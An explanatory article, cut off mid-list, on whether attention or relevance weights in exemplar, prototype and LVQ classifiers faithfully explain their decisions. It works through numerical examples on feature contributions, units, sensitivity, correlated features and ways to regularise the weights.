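# Attention weights as explanations in exemplar and prototype models: what they show and how to test them

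## How the models classify and where the attention weights enter

Exemplar models and prototype models classify a new case by its similarity to what they have stored. An exemplar model stores individual examples, each with its category label. A prototype model stores one or a few summary points per category, often the average of the category's members. Psychologists proposed both to explain how people recognise a thing as a dog or a chair, and argued for decades over which explanation was better. Machine learning has close relatives of both, including learning vector quantization (LVQ), a family of classifiers that learn prototypes from labelled data. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, compared the two literatures and concluded that, from a purely technical point of view, exemplar and prototype models differ only in how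 many points represent a category.

Many of these models also have one adjustable number per feature that scales how much a mismatch on that feature counts. Psychologists call this number an attention weight, and LVQ researchers usually call it a relevance. The weights are few and nonnegative, and each usually belongs to a named feature, so people may be tempted to read them as showing which features the model relied on.

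### The generalized context model

The best-known exemplar model is the generalized context model (GCM), which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s. It treats every case as a point in a space with one coordinate per feature. In laboratory work the coordinates often come from multidimensional scaling, a technique that places items so that the distances between them match people's judgments of how different the items are. Classification then takes three steps.

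The first is to measure the distance between the new case x and each stored example y:

d(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · |xₖ − yₖ|

The model multiplies the size of the mismatch on each feature k by the attention weight wₖ and adds up the results. This sum is called the city-block distance. For features that people perceive as a single whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, modellers tend to use Euclidean distance instead, which squares the mismatches before weighting them and takes the square root of the sum. By convention the weights sum to one, since multiplying them all by the same number would only change the overall scale of the distances.

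Next, the model turns each distance into a similarity:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

Similarity is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The sensitivity parameter c sets how fast it falls. As c increases, distant examples count for less, until only the nearest have much influence on the classification.

Finally, the model adds up the similarities within each category and compares the totals. If S(A) is the summed similarity of x to all stored members of category A, then

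P(A | x) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B) + …)

so a category's probability is its share of the total similarity. Many versions raise each sum to a power γ first. As γ grows, the model chooses the category with the largest total more and more consistently.

Changing the attention weights alone can change how a model classifies an item, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a model has stored two birds of species A, one with a 2 cm bill and 8 cm legs and one with a 4 cm bill and 6 cm legs. It has also stored two of species B, one with a 6 cm bill and 2 cm legs and one with an 8 cm bill and 4 cm legs. A new bird has a 4 cm bill and 3 cm legs. With c and γ both at 1 and a weight of 0.5 on each feature, the new bird's distances are 3.5 and 1.5 to the A birds and 1.5 and 2.5 to the B birds. Species A gets 45 per cent of the total similarity, so B is the more likely classification. If the weights are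 instead 0.8 for the bill and 0.2 for the legs, the distances become 2.6 and 0.6 for A and 1.8 and 3.4 for B, and species A's share rises to 76 per cent.

### One stored point per category

A prototype model replaces the stored examples of each category with a single point. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, write both kinds of model in the same form: a summary of the category, a similarity function and a choice rule. Only the summary differs, so the sum in the last step has one term per category and the rest of the calculation stays the same. In the bird example, the average is a 3 cm bill with 7 cm legs for species A and a 7 cm bill with 3 cm legs for species B. Equal attention weights give species A a probability of 27 per cent, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give it 69 per cent.

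Unlike a set of stored examples, an average doesn't record how much the members of a category vary. Zubek and Kuncheva recall a standard illustration in which a sphere halfway in size between a watermelon and a basketball is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary more in size. Laboratory experiments with simple artificial stimuli have mostly favoured exemplar models. But when Battleday and colleagues used photographs and took the features from image-recognition networks, simple prototype models predicted people's choices better. This dispute has limited bearing on how to read attention weights, because the weights enter both models at the same place.

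Relevance LVQ keeps the weighted mismatch and drops the probabilities. Its distance, in the form that Mohammadi, Babai and Wilkinson (2024), in *Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization*, give for the standard version, is

d(x, p) = Σₖ λₖ · (xₖ − pₖ)²

where p is a prototype and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. The classifier finds the nearest prototype and assigns its class. With the two average birds as prototypes, equal relevances put the new bird at 8.5 from A and 4.5 from B, so it goes to B; relevances of 0.8 and 0.2 put it at 4.0 from A and 7.2 from B, so it goes to A. Apart from the squaring, and as long as each class has one prototype, this is the decision a prototype model approaches when γ becomes very large. The squaring does matter when someone compares weights across models, because a mismatch of 4 counts sixteen times as much as a mismatch of 1 in relevance LVQ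 and only four times as much under city-block distance. A weight of 0.2 in one is not a weight of 0.2 in the other.

LVQ prototypes also need not be averages. Training moves them to wherever they separate the classes well, and a class may have several.

### Where the weights come from

In psychology, people classify the stimuli and the researcher adjusts the model until it reproduces their answers. If 30 of 40 participants put a stimulus in category A, a well-fitted GCM should give A a probability near 0.75, whether or not A is correct. Battleday and colleagues did this with over 500,000 judgments of 10,000 photographs in ten categories, choosing the parameter values that made the observed judgments most probable. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) applied the GCM to an experiment in which participants learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten categories.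 The goal was to predict how often people would put each rock in each category. A version with attention weights had 16 free parameters.

Other models learn their attention weights from prediction errors. In *ALCOVE*, Kruschke built the GCM's similarity calculation into a neural network with one hidden node for every training example. The network predicts a category, receives the correct one, and shifts its attention weights in the direction that reduces the squared error. Suppose four stimuli sit at the corners of a square, with the two on the left in one category and the two on the right in the other. The weight on the horizontal feature rises and the weight on the vertical one falls, which moves the categories apart and the members of each closer together. ALCOVE also learns association weights, which link each stored example to each category and can be negative, so the attention weights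 are only part of what it learns. When Kruschke fits the model to human data, he adjusts four parameters: the sensitivity, a scaling constant in the choice rule and two learning rates. The attention weights then follow from the training sequence. *Why shared attention vectors fail* (Dome, 2026) showed that, in a related class of networks, a single shared set of attention weights can collapse to zero when the network predicts several outcomes at once.

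Relevance LVQ also learns from classification error. *Relevance determination in learning vector quantization* (Bojer, Hammer and colleagues, 2001) introduced the first version, in which all features start with equal relevance. The algorithm takes a training case, finds the nearest prototype and checks whether its label is right. It then changes each feature's relevance in proportion to the mismatch between the case and the prototype on that feature, lowering it if the label is right and raising it if the label is wrong. Finally, it sets any negative relevance to zero and rescales the whole set. Features on which cases are close to the right prototype therefore gain relevance at the expense of the others.

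A year later *Generalized relevance learning vector quantization* (2002) replaced this rule with gradient descent on an explicit error function. For each training case the function uses the quantity

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The value is negative exactly when the classifier gets the case right. Training moves the prototypes and the relevances together so as to push μ down across the training set.

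### What a weight explanation claims

A weight explanation is the claim that a model relied on each feature in proportion to its attention weight. In the bird example, where the bill has a weight of 0.8 and the legs 0.2, the explanation would be that the classifier relied on the bill four times as heavily as on the legs. Similar claims are common in the LVQ literature. For instance, Mohammadi and colleagues describe relevances as a way to observe which features play a bigger role in predictions.

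Such a claim can be plausible or faithful, and the two are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can be either one without the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that forecasts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. Few people would find this plausible, but if the system does base its forecasts on that premise, the explanation is faithful, and the system's designer badly needs to know about it.

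The opposite case is more dangerous because nothing about it looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional question-answering system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users do better with the highlights because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. More realistically, Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation for it.

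Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that human opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. An ornithologist can confirm that a heavy weight on bill length agrees with ornithology, but only the classifier's behaviour can show whether its decisions depend that much on bill length. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a gap between them. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

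### Decision, data or mind

People use attention weights to explain a model's decision, the structure of the data, or the mind of a person whose answers the model reproduces. The same weights can be a faithful explanation of one of these and a poor explanation of another.

For example, Bojer and colleagues trained relevance LVQ on a standard data set of 150 irises, with four measurements per flower and three classes. Typical relevances were 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.89. When they removed the first three measurements, accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that the classifier depended on the fourth alone. It would go too far to conclude that only the fourth measurement distinguishes the classes, because the other three may well carry information that this classifier did not use. The classifier was right on about 95 per cent of the flowers it had not seen, and Bojer and colleagues note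 that perfect accuracy might be possible with more of the measurements.

Scientists who train a classifier often care more about the data than the classifier. In *New classification method for the dynamical state of galaxy clusters*, Kim, Canducci and colleagues (2026) ranked measurements by how much they help to tell merging clusters from settled ones. The magnitude difference came first and the offset of the cluster's centre second. Their Bayesian classifier has no attention weights, but users of relevance LVQ also want this kind of result about the data. Writing on relevance learning often blurs the difference between describing the data and describing the model. *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (2025) describes a feature's relevance as its "importance in the classification problem", which refers to the problem rather than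 to a model trained on it.

A psychologist who fits the GCM to the rock sorters' answers is using the model to find out what the sorters attended to. Even a perfect account of how the model calculates would not show whether people calculate the same way.

The model's decision seems the easiest of these to explain, because the weights are part of the calculation that produces the answer. Explaining it doesn't require a second model to approximate the first. The weights also act directly on the features. In the GCM or relevance LVQ, a weight on bill length multiplies a difference in bill length. If wₖ is zero, feature k drops out of every distance and its value cannot affect the output. Attention weights in neural language models offer no such guarantee. As Wiegreffe and Pinter explain, the network blends information from neighbouring words before it applies the weights, so the vector at the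 position of "movie" might be only 80 per cent "movie", with the rest drawn from "the" and "good". A high weight at that position therefore does not show that the word "movie" mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same testing as any other, and the first relevance LVQ paper already contains a case that supports them. Bojer and colleagues trained the classifier to tell poisonous from edible mushrooms, with 22 attributes coded as 117 separate inputs. Input 83 ranked among the highest in every version they trained, with a relevance above 0.1. Every mushroom in the data has the same value for this input, so, as Bojer and colleagues point out, it contributed nothing to the classification. Its relevance was high because, after a correct classification, the learning rule lowers each input's relevance in proportion to its mismatch with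 the prototype. An input with no mismatch keeps its relevance, which then rises when the algorithm rescales the set.

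## Working out what a weight contributes to one decision

The constant mushroom input had a high relevance but no effect because a weight acts only by multiplying a mismatch. If a case mismatches every category equally on a feature, that feature cannot favour one category over another, however large its weight. Working out what a feature contributed to a decision therefore means comparing its mismatches across categories. For the simplest models, a few lines of arithmetic give the exact contribution.

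### One prototype per category

Suppose a model has a prototype a for category A and a prototype b for category B, uses city-block distance, and has γ set to 1. Each category's probability is its share of the same total similarity, so the total cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = exp(−c · d(x, a)) / exp(−c · d(x, b))

Taking logarithms and writing out the two distances gives

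log-odds for A = c · Σₖ wₖ · (|xₖ − bₖ| − |xₖ − aₖ|)

Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 0.5, positive values favour A, and negative values favour B. Each feature has its own term in the sum, which involves no other feature, so the term for feature k is that feature's contribution. The contributions add up exactly to the output.

The bracket measures how much closer the case is to A's prototype than to B's on feature k. It cannot exceed the gap between the two prototypes on that feature, so a large weight can contribute very little if the prototypes are nearly the same there.

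Take prototypes A = (1, 1, 1) and B = (0, 1, 0), weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and c = 4. The new case is (1, 0, 0). On feature 1 it matches A and differs from B by 1, which contributes 4 × 0.3 × 1 = 1.2 to the log-odds of A. On feature 3 it matches B and differs from A by 1, which contributes −0.4. On feature 2 it differs from both prototypes by 1, so the weight of 0.6 contributes 0. The log-odds sum to 0.8, so P(A) is 0.69.

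Both prototypes have the same value for feature 2, so every case is equally far from both on that feature. Feature 2 therefore contributes nothing to this or any other decision, and setting its weight to zero would leave every probability unchanged. Yet according to the weight explanation, the model relied on feature 2 twice as much as on feature 1 and six times as much as on feature 3.

The same problem occurs in a milder form in less contrived models. In the bird example, the average bird of species A has a 3 cm bill and 7 cm legs, and the average bird of species B has a 7 cm bill and 3 cm legs. Suppose the bill has a weight of 0.8, the legs have a weight of 0.2, and c = 1. For the bird with a 4 cm bill and 3 cm legs, the bill contributes +1.6 and the legs contribute −0.8, so the bill's contribution is only twice as large as the legs' even though its weight is four times as large. For a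 bird with a 5 cm bill and 3 cm legs, the bill contributes nothing because 5 cm is midway between the prototypes. The resulting P(A) of 0.31 is due entirely to the legs, which have only a fifth of the weight.

These contributions are measured from the midpoint between the prototypes, so they do not directly show the effect of changing a feature's value. In the three-feature example, feature 1 contributes 1.2, but changing it from 1 to 0 lowers the log-odds by 2.4, because its contribution goes from +1.2 to −1.2. P(A) then falls from 0.69 to 0.17. Both numbers, 1.2 and 2.4, are correct, so anyone reporting a contribution should say which one they mean.

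With squared distances, as in relevance LVQ, the terms still add up. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, worked this out for k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of several cluster centres. The squares of the case's own values cancel in the subtraction, and what remains is a linear score in which feature k has the coefficient 2(aₖ − bₖ). Adding relevances to the distance turns the coefficient into 2λₖ(aₖ − bₖ), and the contribution becomes

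λₖ · ((xₖ − bₖ)² − (xₖ − aₖ)²) = 2λₖ · (aₖ − bₖ) · (xₖ − mₖ)

where mₖ is the midpoint between the prototypes. Doubling the gap between the prototypes therefore changes the coefficient just as much as doubling the relevance does. LVQ training adjusts both, so the relevance is only half of what training has learned about the feature.

Euclidean distance is a little more awkward because of its square root. The difference between the two distances equals the difference between their squares divided by their sum:

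d(x, b) − d(x, a) = Σₖ wₖ · ((xₖ − bₖ)² − (xₖ − aₖ)²) / (d(x, a) + d(x, b))

The features' contributions keep the same signs and proportions as in the squared version. But the divisor depends on all the features, so changing one feature also changes the size of the others' contributions.

With more than two categories, a feature's contribution also depends on which alternative the chosen category is compared with. A feature that A and B share may separate A from C. Kauffmann and colleagues show that the log-odds of one cluster against all the others are a smoothed minimum over the competing clusters, in which the closest competitor counts most. Two cases in the same category can therefore depend on different features just because their closest competing categories differ.

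### Several stored examples per category

In an exemplar model, the log-odds for A are log S(A) − log S(B), where S(A) and S(B) are sums of similarities. Each similarity combines all the features, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into one part per feature.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, make this comparison easier to read. They study support vector machines, classifiers that keep selected training examples and add up a case's similarities to them, with a learned strength for each example. Applied to the GCM, their step is to convert each summed similarity back into a distance:

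D(A) = −(1/c) · log S(A)

D(A) is a soft minimum of the distances to A's exemplars. When c is large, D(A) is close to the distance to the nearest exemplar, and extra exemplars nearby make it smaller. The log-odds are c · (D(B) − D(A)), the same form as with two prototypes. However, D(A) is not a sum over features, so the log-odds no longer split directly into a contribution from each feature.

It is still possible to calculate what a small change in a weight would do. Give each exemplar in a category a share equal to its similarity to the case divided by the category's total. Then use those shares to average the exemplars' mismatches on feature k, and call the result M(A, k) for category A and M(B, k) for category B. Differentiating the log-odds with respect to wₖ gives

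effect of wₖ = c · (M(B, k) − M(A, k))

An exemplar that closely resembles the case has a large share, so it counts heavily in the average. With only one exemplar per category, multiplying this effect by wₖ gives the same contribution as in the prototype model.

When each species has several stored birds, multiplying each weight by its effect may give contributions that don't add up to the log-odds. In the four-bird example, species A has birds with bills and legs of (2, 8) and (4, 6) cm, species B has (6, 2) and (8, 4), and the new bird is (4, 3). With equal weights and c = 1, the second A bird has 88 per cent of A's similarity, and the first B bird has 73 per cent of B's. Weighted by these shares, the average bill mismatch is 0.24 cm for A and 2.54 cm for B, so the effect of the bill's weight is 2.30. The effect of the legs' weight is −2.24. Multiplying each effect by its weight of 0.5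 gives +1.15 for the bill and −1.12 for the legs. These add up to +0.03, in favour of A, but the actual log-odds are −0.19, in favour of B.

The missing −0.22 comes from the way similarity is spread within each category. The exact equation is

log-odds for A = Σₖ wₖ · c · (M(B, k) − M(A, k)) + H(A) − H(B)

where H is the entropy of a category's similarity shares, −Σⱼ pⱼ · log pⱼ, which is larger when the shares are more even. Both B birds are moderately close to the new one, while A depends mostly on a single bird, and B gains from having two. That gain belongs to no feature in particular. There are ways to divide it up, Shapley values among them, but each requires a further decision about what counts as a fair division.

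The shares depend on every feature and every weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the effect of the bill's weight falls from 2.30 to 2.10, because more of B's similarity now comes from the bird with the 6 cm bill. An effect calculated at one setting of the weights therefore applies only to that setting.

Bley and colleagues get feature contributions from their support vector machines by treating the shares as constant near the case. They say this approximation is especially good when one pair of examples from opposite classes dominates, or when examples of the same class lie close together and the classes are far apart. Although the method was built for this kind of model, the user still has to choose a reference point, which can lie anywhere between the origin of the data and the midpoint between two examples. Intermediate settings gave the most accurate explanations in their experiments.

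### Equal weights and unequal dependence

A small category structure shows how far the weights can be from the dependence of a single decision. Blair, Watson and colleagues (2009), in *Extremely Selective Attention*, used it in an experiment that tracked people's eye movements while they learned the categories. Nosofsky and Hu (2022), in *Category structure and region-specific selective attention*, list its eight items, each with three features that take the value 1 or 2:

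| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| A1 | 111, 112 |
| A2 | 121, 122 |
| B1 | 211, 221 |
| B2 | 212, 222 |

Feature 1 separates the A categories from the B categories. Feature 2 then separates A1 from A2, and feature 3 separates B1 from B2.

Suppose a GCM has stored all eight items and gives each feature a weight of one third, with c = 6. Each mismatch then multiplies similarity by exp(−2), or about 0.135. Item 111 has a summed similarity of 1.135 to A1, 0.154 to A2, 0.154 to B1 and 0.021 to B2. P(A1) is therefore 0.776.

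Changing one feature of item 111 at a time shows what that probability depends on. The last column repeats the calculation with weights of about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, which maximise the mean log-probability of the correct category over the eight items when c is 6.

| Item | Feature changed | P(A1), equal weights | P(A1), optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | none | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| 211 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.063 |
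| 121 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.138 |
| 112 | 3 | 0.776 | 0.787 |

Feature 3 has a third of the total weight in one model and 29 per cent in the other, but changing it does not affect the probability of A1. For the B items, features 2 and 3 swap roles. Under equal weights, changing feature 2 of item 211 leaves P(B1) at 0.776, while changing feature 3 lowers it to 0.105.

Optimising the weights doesn't help because the same weights have to apply to all eight items. Feature 1 matters for every item, so it gets the most weight. Features 2 and 3 each matter for half the items, so they get equal weight. These weights are a reasonable summary of all eight items, but they are wrong about feature 3 for every A item and about feature 2 for every B item.

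The algebra confirms that the flat response to feature 3 is no accident of the chosen numbers. For any A item, the probability of the correct category is

1 / ((1 + exp(−c · w₁)) · (1 + exp(−c · w₂)))

and w₃ does not appear. For B items, w₃ takes the place of w₂. Individual comparisons between categories do involve w₃. Raising it while holding the other weights fixed would make item 111 less likely to be an A1 relative to B1, and more likely relative to B2. The two effects cancel exactly in P(A1). Changing the value of feature 3 likewise alters how the small remaining probability divides between B1 and B2. "Feature 3 has no effect" is thus true of the probability that item 111 belongs to A1, and false of the model's full set of outputs.

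The reason is that every stored A exemplar has a twin in the same category that differs from it only on feature 3. When feature 3 of the new item changes, the twin that matched it on that feature no longer does and the other twin now does, so the category's total stays the same. The B exemplars are paired in the same way on feature 2.

Regrouping the B items changes how much the model's decisions depend on feature 3 without changing any weight. If B1 contains 211 and 212, and B2 contains 221 and 222, with the weights still at one third and c still at 6, then each item shares its category with the item that differs from it only on feature 3. Changing that feature therefore has no effect on the probability of the correct category for any of the eight items. Someone who had only the weights could not tell that the original model uses feature 3 for half its items and the regrouped model uses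 it for none.

A model with one global set of weights can therefore depend on different features in different cases, even without a mechanism for shifting attention between them. The stored examples also help explain any single decision, so a list of weights is not a complete explanation.

### Direction

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature counted for or against a category. In the three-feature example, feature 1 favoured A and feature 3 favoured B, but their weights of 0.3 and 0.1 do not show this difference. The direction depends on where the case lies relative to the prototypes. If the case had been (0, 0, 1), the contributions of features 1 and 3 would have had the same sizes but opposite signs.

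In ALCOVE, Kruschke's network version of the GCM, the association weights determine which category each exemplar node favors, and the attention weights only affect how strongly the node responds. In a network with two categories, swapping their association weights would reverse every preference without changing the attention weights.

The direction of an input's effect can also vary within one model, as Bley and colleagues found with 4,894 Portuguese white wines. They trained support vector machines to predict from chemical measurements whether tasters had rated a wine above or below 5 out of 10. An earlier analysis of the same data had identified the most influential measurements, but not whether each raised or lowered the predicted quality. In the more flexible of their models, a moderate amount of sugar raised the predicted quality of wines low in chloride, while more or less sugar than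 that lowered it. In wines high in chloride, more sugar lowered the prediction. Acidity raised the prediction for sweet wines and lowered it for wines with little sugar.

The distances in these models have no attention weights, so every measurement counts equally. All the variation in the size and sign of a measurement's effect comes from the stored wines and their learned strengths. An attention weight for sugar would be a single positive number, so it could not represent an effect that changes direction with chloride.

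Attention over whole images has the same limitation. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) had neural networks label sets of handwritten digits by whether each set contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. A standard network's attention weights scored 87 out of 100 at picking out the digits that supported the correct label. When low attention was also used to pick out digits that counted against the label, the average score for the two kinds of evidence was only 53. This shows that it can be a mistake to treat low attention as evidence against a label, but it is only an analogy for the GCM, whose weights apply to features in a distance rather than to whole images.

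### Units

A weight multiplies a mismatch, and the size of the mismatch depends on the units. Suppose the birds' bills are recorded in millimetres while their legs stay in centimetres. Every bill mismatch becomes ten times larger, so the bill's weight has to shrink from 0.8 to 0.08 to compensate. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives 0.29 for the bill and 0.71 for the legs, with c reduced from 1 to 0.28. The model makes the same decisions as before, but the larger weight is now on the legs instead of the bill.

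Some features have no natural unit. Nosofsky and Hu asked people to classify rectangles that varied in colour (red or blue), height and the position of a vertical line inside them. They coded the four levels of height and the four line positions from 1 to 4, and arbitrarily coded red as 1 and blue as 4. In one condition, the standard GCM fitted best with weights of 0.37 for colour, 0.33 for line position and 0.30 for height, and a c of 4.59.

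If blue were coded as 2 instead, the colour mismatch would fall from 3 to 1, and the model could make identical predictions with weights of 0.64, 0.19 and 0.17 and c at 8.01. So the data do not show that people gave colour either 37 or 64 per cent of their attention. Nosofsky and Hu warn that the colour weight cannot be meaningfully compared with the other two, because they had not scaled the dimensions psychologically.

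A common remedy is to standardise the features first. Bley and colleagues, for example, rescaled every feature in their benchmark data to a mean of zero and a variance of one before training. Each weight then refers to a mismatch of one standard deviation, which at least gives every feature the same kind of unit. But the standard deviation depends on the sample. If a second sample of birds contains a few very long bills, one standard deviation of bill length is more centimetres in that sample, and the same model of the species would need a larger weight on bill length.

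In psychological models, scaling the features by how dissimilar people judge the items to be brings the weights closer to their intended meaning. But working out a weight's contribution to one decision also requires the actual mismatches between the item being classified and the exemplars or prototypes it is compared with.

### Sensitivity

The weights and the sensitivity parameter c enter every distance calculation as a product, c · wₖ. Because the weights are fixed to sum to one, c sets the overall scale, and the weights alone cannot show how strongly any feature moves the output. In the three-feature example, c = 4 gave log-odds of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. With c = 40 and the same weights, the log-odds are 8, the probability is 0.9997, and feature 3's contribution grows from −0.4 to −4. Comparisons between two models should therefore use c · wₖ, with the features in the same units.

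In an exemplar model, c also affects the similarity shares, so a feature's effect reflects broad averages when c is small and can differ sharply between neighbouring cases when c is large. The wine models fit this pattern. When Bley and colleagues set the parameter that plays the role of c to 0.0001, the relationships between the measurements and predicted quality were nearly straight lines, and the curves and reversals appeared at 0.2.

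The best weights can change with c. For the eight-item structure, the weights that maximise the mean log-probability of the correct category are (0.42, 0.29, 0.29) at c = 6, about (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) at c = 20, and (1, 0, 0) at c = 1. At c = 1, similarity falls off so slowly that the model cannot assign a high probability to either category for any item, and the best weights put everything on feature 1, which is useful for all eight items. The model then cannot tell A1 from A2. The categories and the criterion are the same in all three calculations, so a weight of zero on features 2 and 3 would be poor evidence that those features carry no information about the categories.

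The exponent γ is a further complication because it also makes the model's choices more or less decisive. In a prototype model with one point per category, c and γ appear only as a product, so no set of decisions can separate them. In an exemplar model they have different roles in principle, because c affects the shares and γ does not, but this difference may help little in practice. In the eight-item structure with equal weights, for example, c = 3 and γ = 2 give exactly the same probabilities for all eight items as c = 6 and γ = 1.

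Nosofsky and Hu report that c and γ are difficult to estimate separately in experiments like theirs, and they hold γ at 1. That is a sensible simplification, but other studies let γ vary. In a prototype model, the quantity to compare between studies is therefore γ · c · wₖ, which readers can't calculate if a paper reports only the weights.

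## Checking whether different weights would give the same decisions

Even if a paper reports γ, c and every weight, many other sets of weights may fit equally well. This is most likely when features are correlated. In the simplest case, one feature exactly copies another.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model has prototypes A = (1, 1, 1) and B = (0, 0, 0), uses city-block distance, and has c = 5 and γ = 1. In every training case, features 1 and 2 have the same value, perhaps because someone recorded one measurement twice under different names. The table shows the results for two new cases under three sets of weights.

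| Weights | P(A) for (1, 1, 0) | P(A) for (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

In the case (1, 1, 0), the first two features agree, as they did throughout training. Together they contribute 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the log-odds of A, no matter how the 0.6 is split between them, and feature 3 contributes −2. The split makes no difference in any training case either, so the training data cannot determine it. In the case (1, 0, 1), the first two features disagree, so the model's answer depends on the split.

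An exemplar model has the same problem. If features 1 and 2 agree in every stored example and every training case, their mismatches are always equal, so only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects any distance. More data of the same kind would not help determine the two weights separately.

Features 1 and 2 carry exactly the same information, but the first set of weights gives feature 2 a weight of zero and the second gives it the whole 0.6. As with the iris measurements, a low weight can accurately show how little the model uses a feature but mislead readers about how much information that feature carries.

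The split often depends on where training started. In ALCOVE and the first version of relevance LVQ, two features with equal mismatches get equal changes to their weights, so weights that start equal stay equal. When a researcher fits the GCM to people's answers, every split of the 0.6 fits equally well, and the result depends on where the search began and stopped.

Two real features rarely agree in every case. But if they differ in only 3 of 200 training cases, those three cases largely determine how the model splits the weight between them, and training on another sample might produce a quite different split.

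### When features can cancel each other

Much of the research on this problem concerns generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), an extension of relevance LVQ. GMLVQ first combines the features into weighted sums and then takes the squared distance between those sums:

d(x, p) = (x − p)ᵀ Λ (x − p), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ

Each row of the matrix Ω holds the coefficients of one weighted sum. The diagonal entry Λₖₖ is the sum of feature k's squared coefficients, which researchers interpret as the feature's relevance. Training rescales Λ so that the relevances sum to one.

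The coefficients can be negative, which makes the problem worse. Suppose Ω has a single row, and features 1 and 2 have equal values in every training case and prototype. The rows (5, −5, 1) and (0, 0, 1) then produce the same distances, because the first two terms cancel. After rescaling, the first row gives relevances of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the second gives 0, 0 and 1. So two features that together have no effect on any training case can have nearly all the relevance. Frénay, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Valid interpretation of feature relevance for linear data mappings*, warn that coefficients easily make irrelevant features look relevant, and relevant ones look irrelevant.

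Astronomical catalogues contain many correlated measurements. In *Galaxy classification*, Nolte, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained GMLVQ to sort 1,295 galaxies into five classes that astronomers had assigned by eye. They used 377 features from five catalogues, one of which consists of quantities calculated from the measurements in another. From each catalogue they kept the most relevant features, enough to make up half of its total relevance, and retrained the classifier on them. The retrained classifier reached 70 per cent accuracy. Its most relevant features included three estimates of stellar mass, as well as ellipticity in two wavelength bands.

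Nolte and colleagues caution that such profiles are not necessarily unique. When two features are highly correlated, GMLVQ may assign both an intermediate relevance, or assign one a high relevance and the other a low one. They therefore take the profile to mean that the top features are enough to reach the reported accuracy, and that other combinations may be enough too. The profile alone doesn't show that a low-ranked measurement is less informative about a galaxy's class than stellar mass is.

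### Removing what the data cannot determine

One remedy is to agree on one of the sets of coefficients that fit equally well. Strickert, Hammer and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures*, worked out which changes to the coefficients make no difference on a given data set. Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues, in *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning*, explain that two rows are equivalent if they differ only in directions along which the training data do not vary. When features 1 and 2 are always equal, (1, −1, 0) is such a direction, and adding any multiple of it to a row leaves every weighted sum unchanged.

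These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix with an eigenvalue of zero. The method finds them and subtracts from each row its component along them. This turns (5, −5, 1) into (0, 0, 1), and both (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4) into (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The result is the unique equivalent row with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

Strickert and Seifert (2012), in *Posterior regularization and attribute assessment of under-determined linear mappings*, show how much coefficients can change while predictions stay nearly the same. They predicted the alcohol content of wines from infrared spectra with 256 channels. They had only 94 training wines, so many sets of coefficients could fit the data perfectly. Their procedure reduced the sum of squared coefficients of a least-squares model from about 129,000 to about 1,000, but the correlation between predicted and actual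 alcohol content in 30 test wines changed only from 0.990 to 0.995. The original coefficients jumped erratically from one channel to the next, while the new ones formed smooth bands like the spectra. Reading the coefficients as explanations would therefore give very different explanations for nearly identical predictions.

The same idea works for the GCM, except that the modeller should look for redundancy among the mismatches rather than the features, because city-block distance depends on the sizes of the mismatches. The modeller lists the mismatch on every feature for each pair of a training case and a stored example. If some change to the weights leaves the weighted sum of mismatches the same for every pair, the data cannot determine which of the two sets of weights is right.

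A unique answer can still be misleading. Minimizing the sum of squares spreads a coefficient evenly over all copies of a feature. If feature 1 had ten copies in all, each would get a coefficient of 0.06 instead of one getting 0.6. Before rescaling, each copy's relevance would be 0.0036, compared with 0.16 for feature 3. The ten relevances would add up to only 0.036, although the ten copies together affect the weighted sum exactly as much as a single coefficient of 0.6 does. Schulz and colleagues object that the method may give a feature a low weight only because many others resemble it.

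### Bounds on each weight

Instead of choosing one set of coefficients, Frénay and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest relevance that each feature could have. Schulz and colleagues extended the method to GMLVQ and similar classifiers. For each row of Ω, it works as follows:

1. Among all equivalent rows, find the smallest possible sum of absolute coefficients.
2. For each feature, find the smallest and largest absolute coefficient it has in any equivalent row with that sum.

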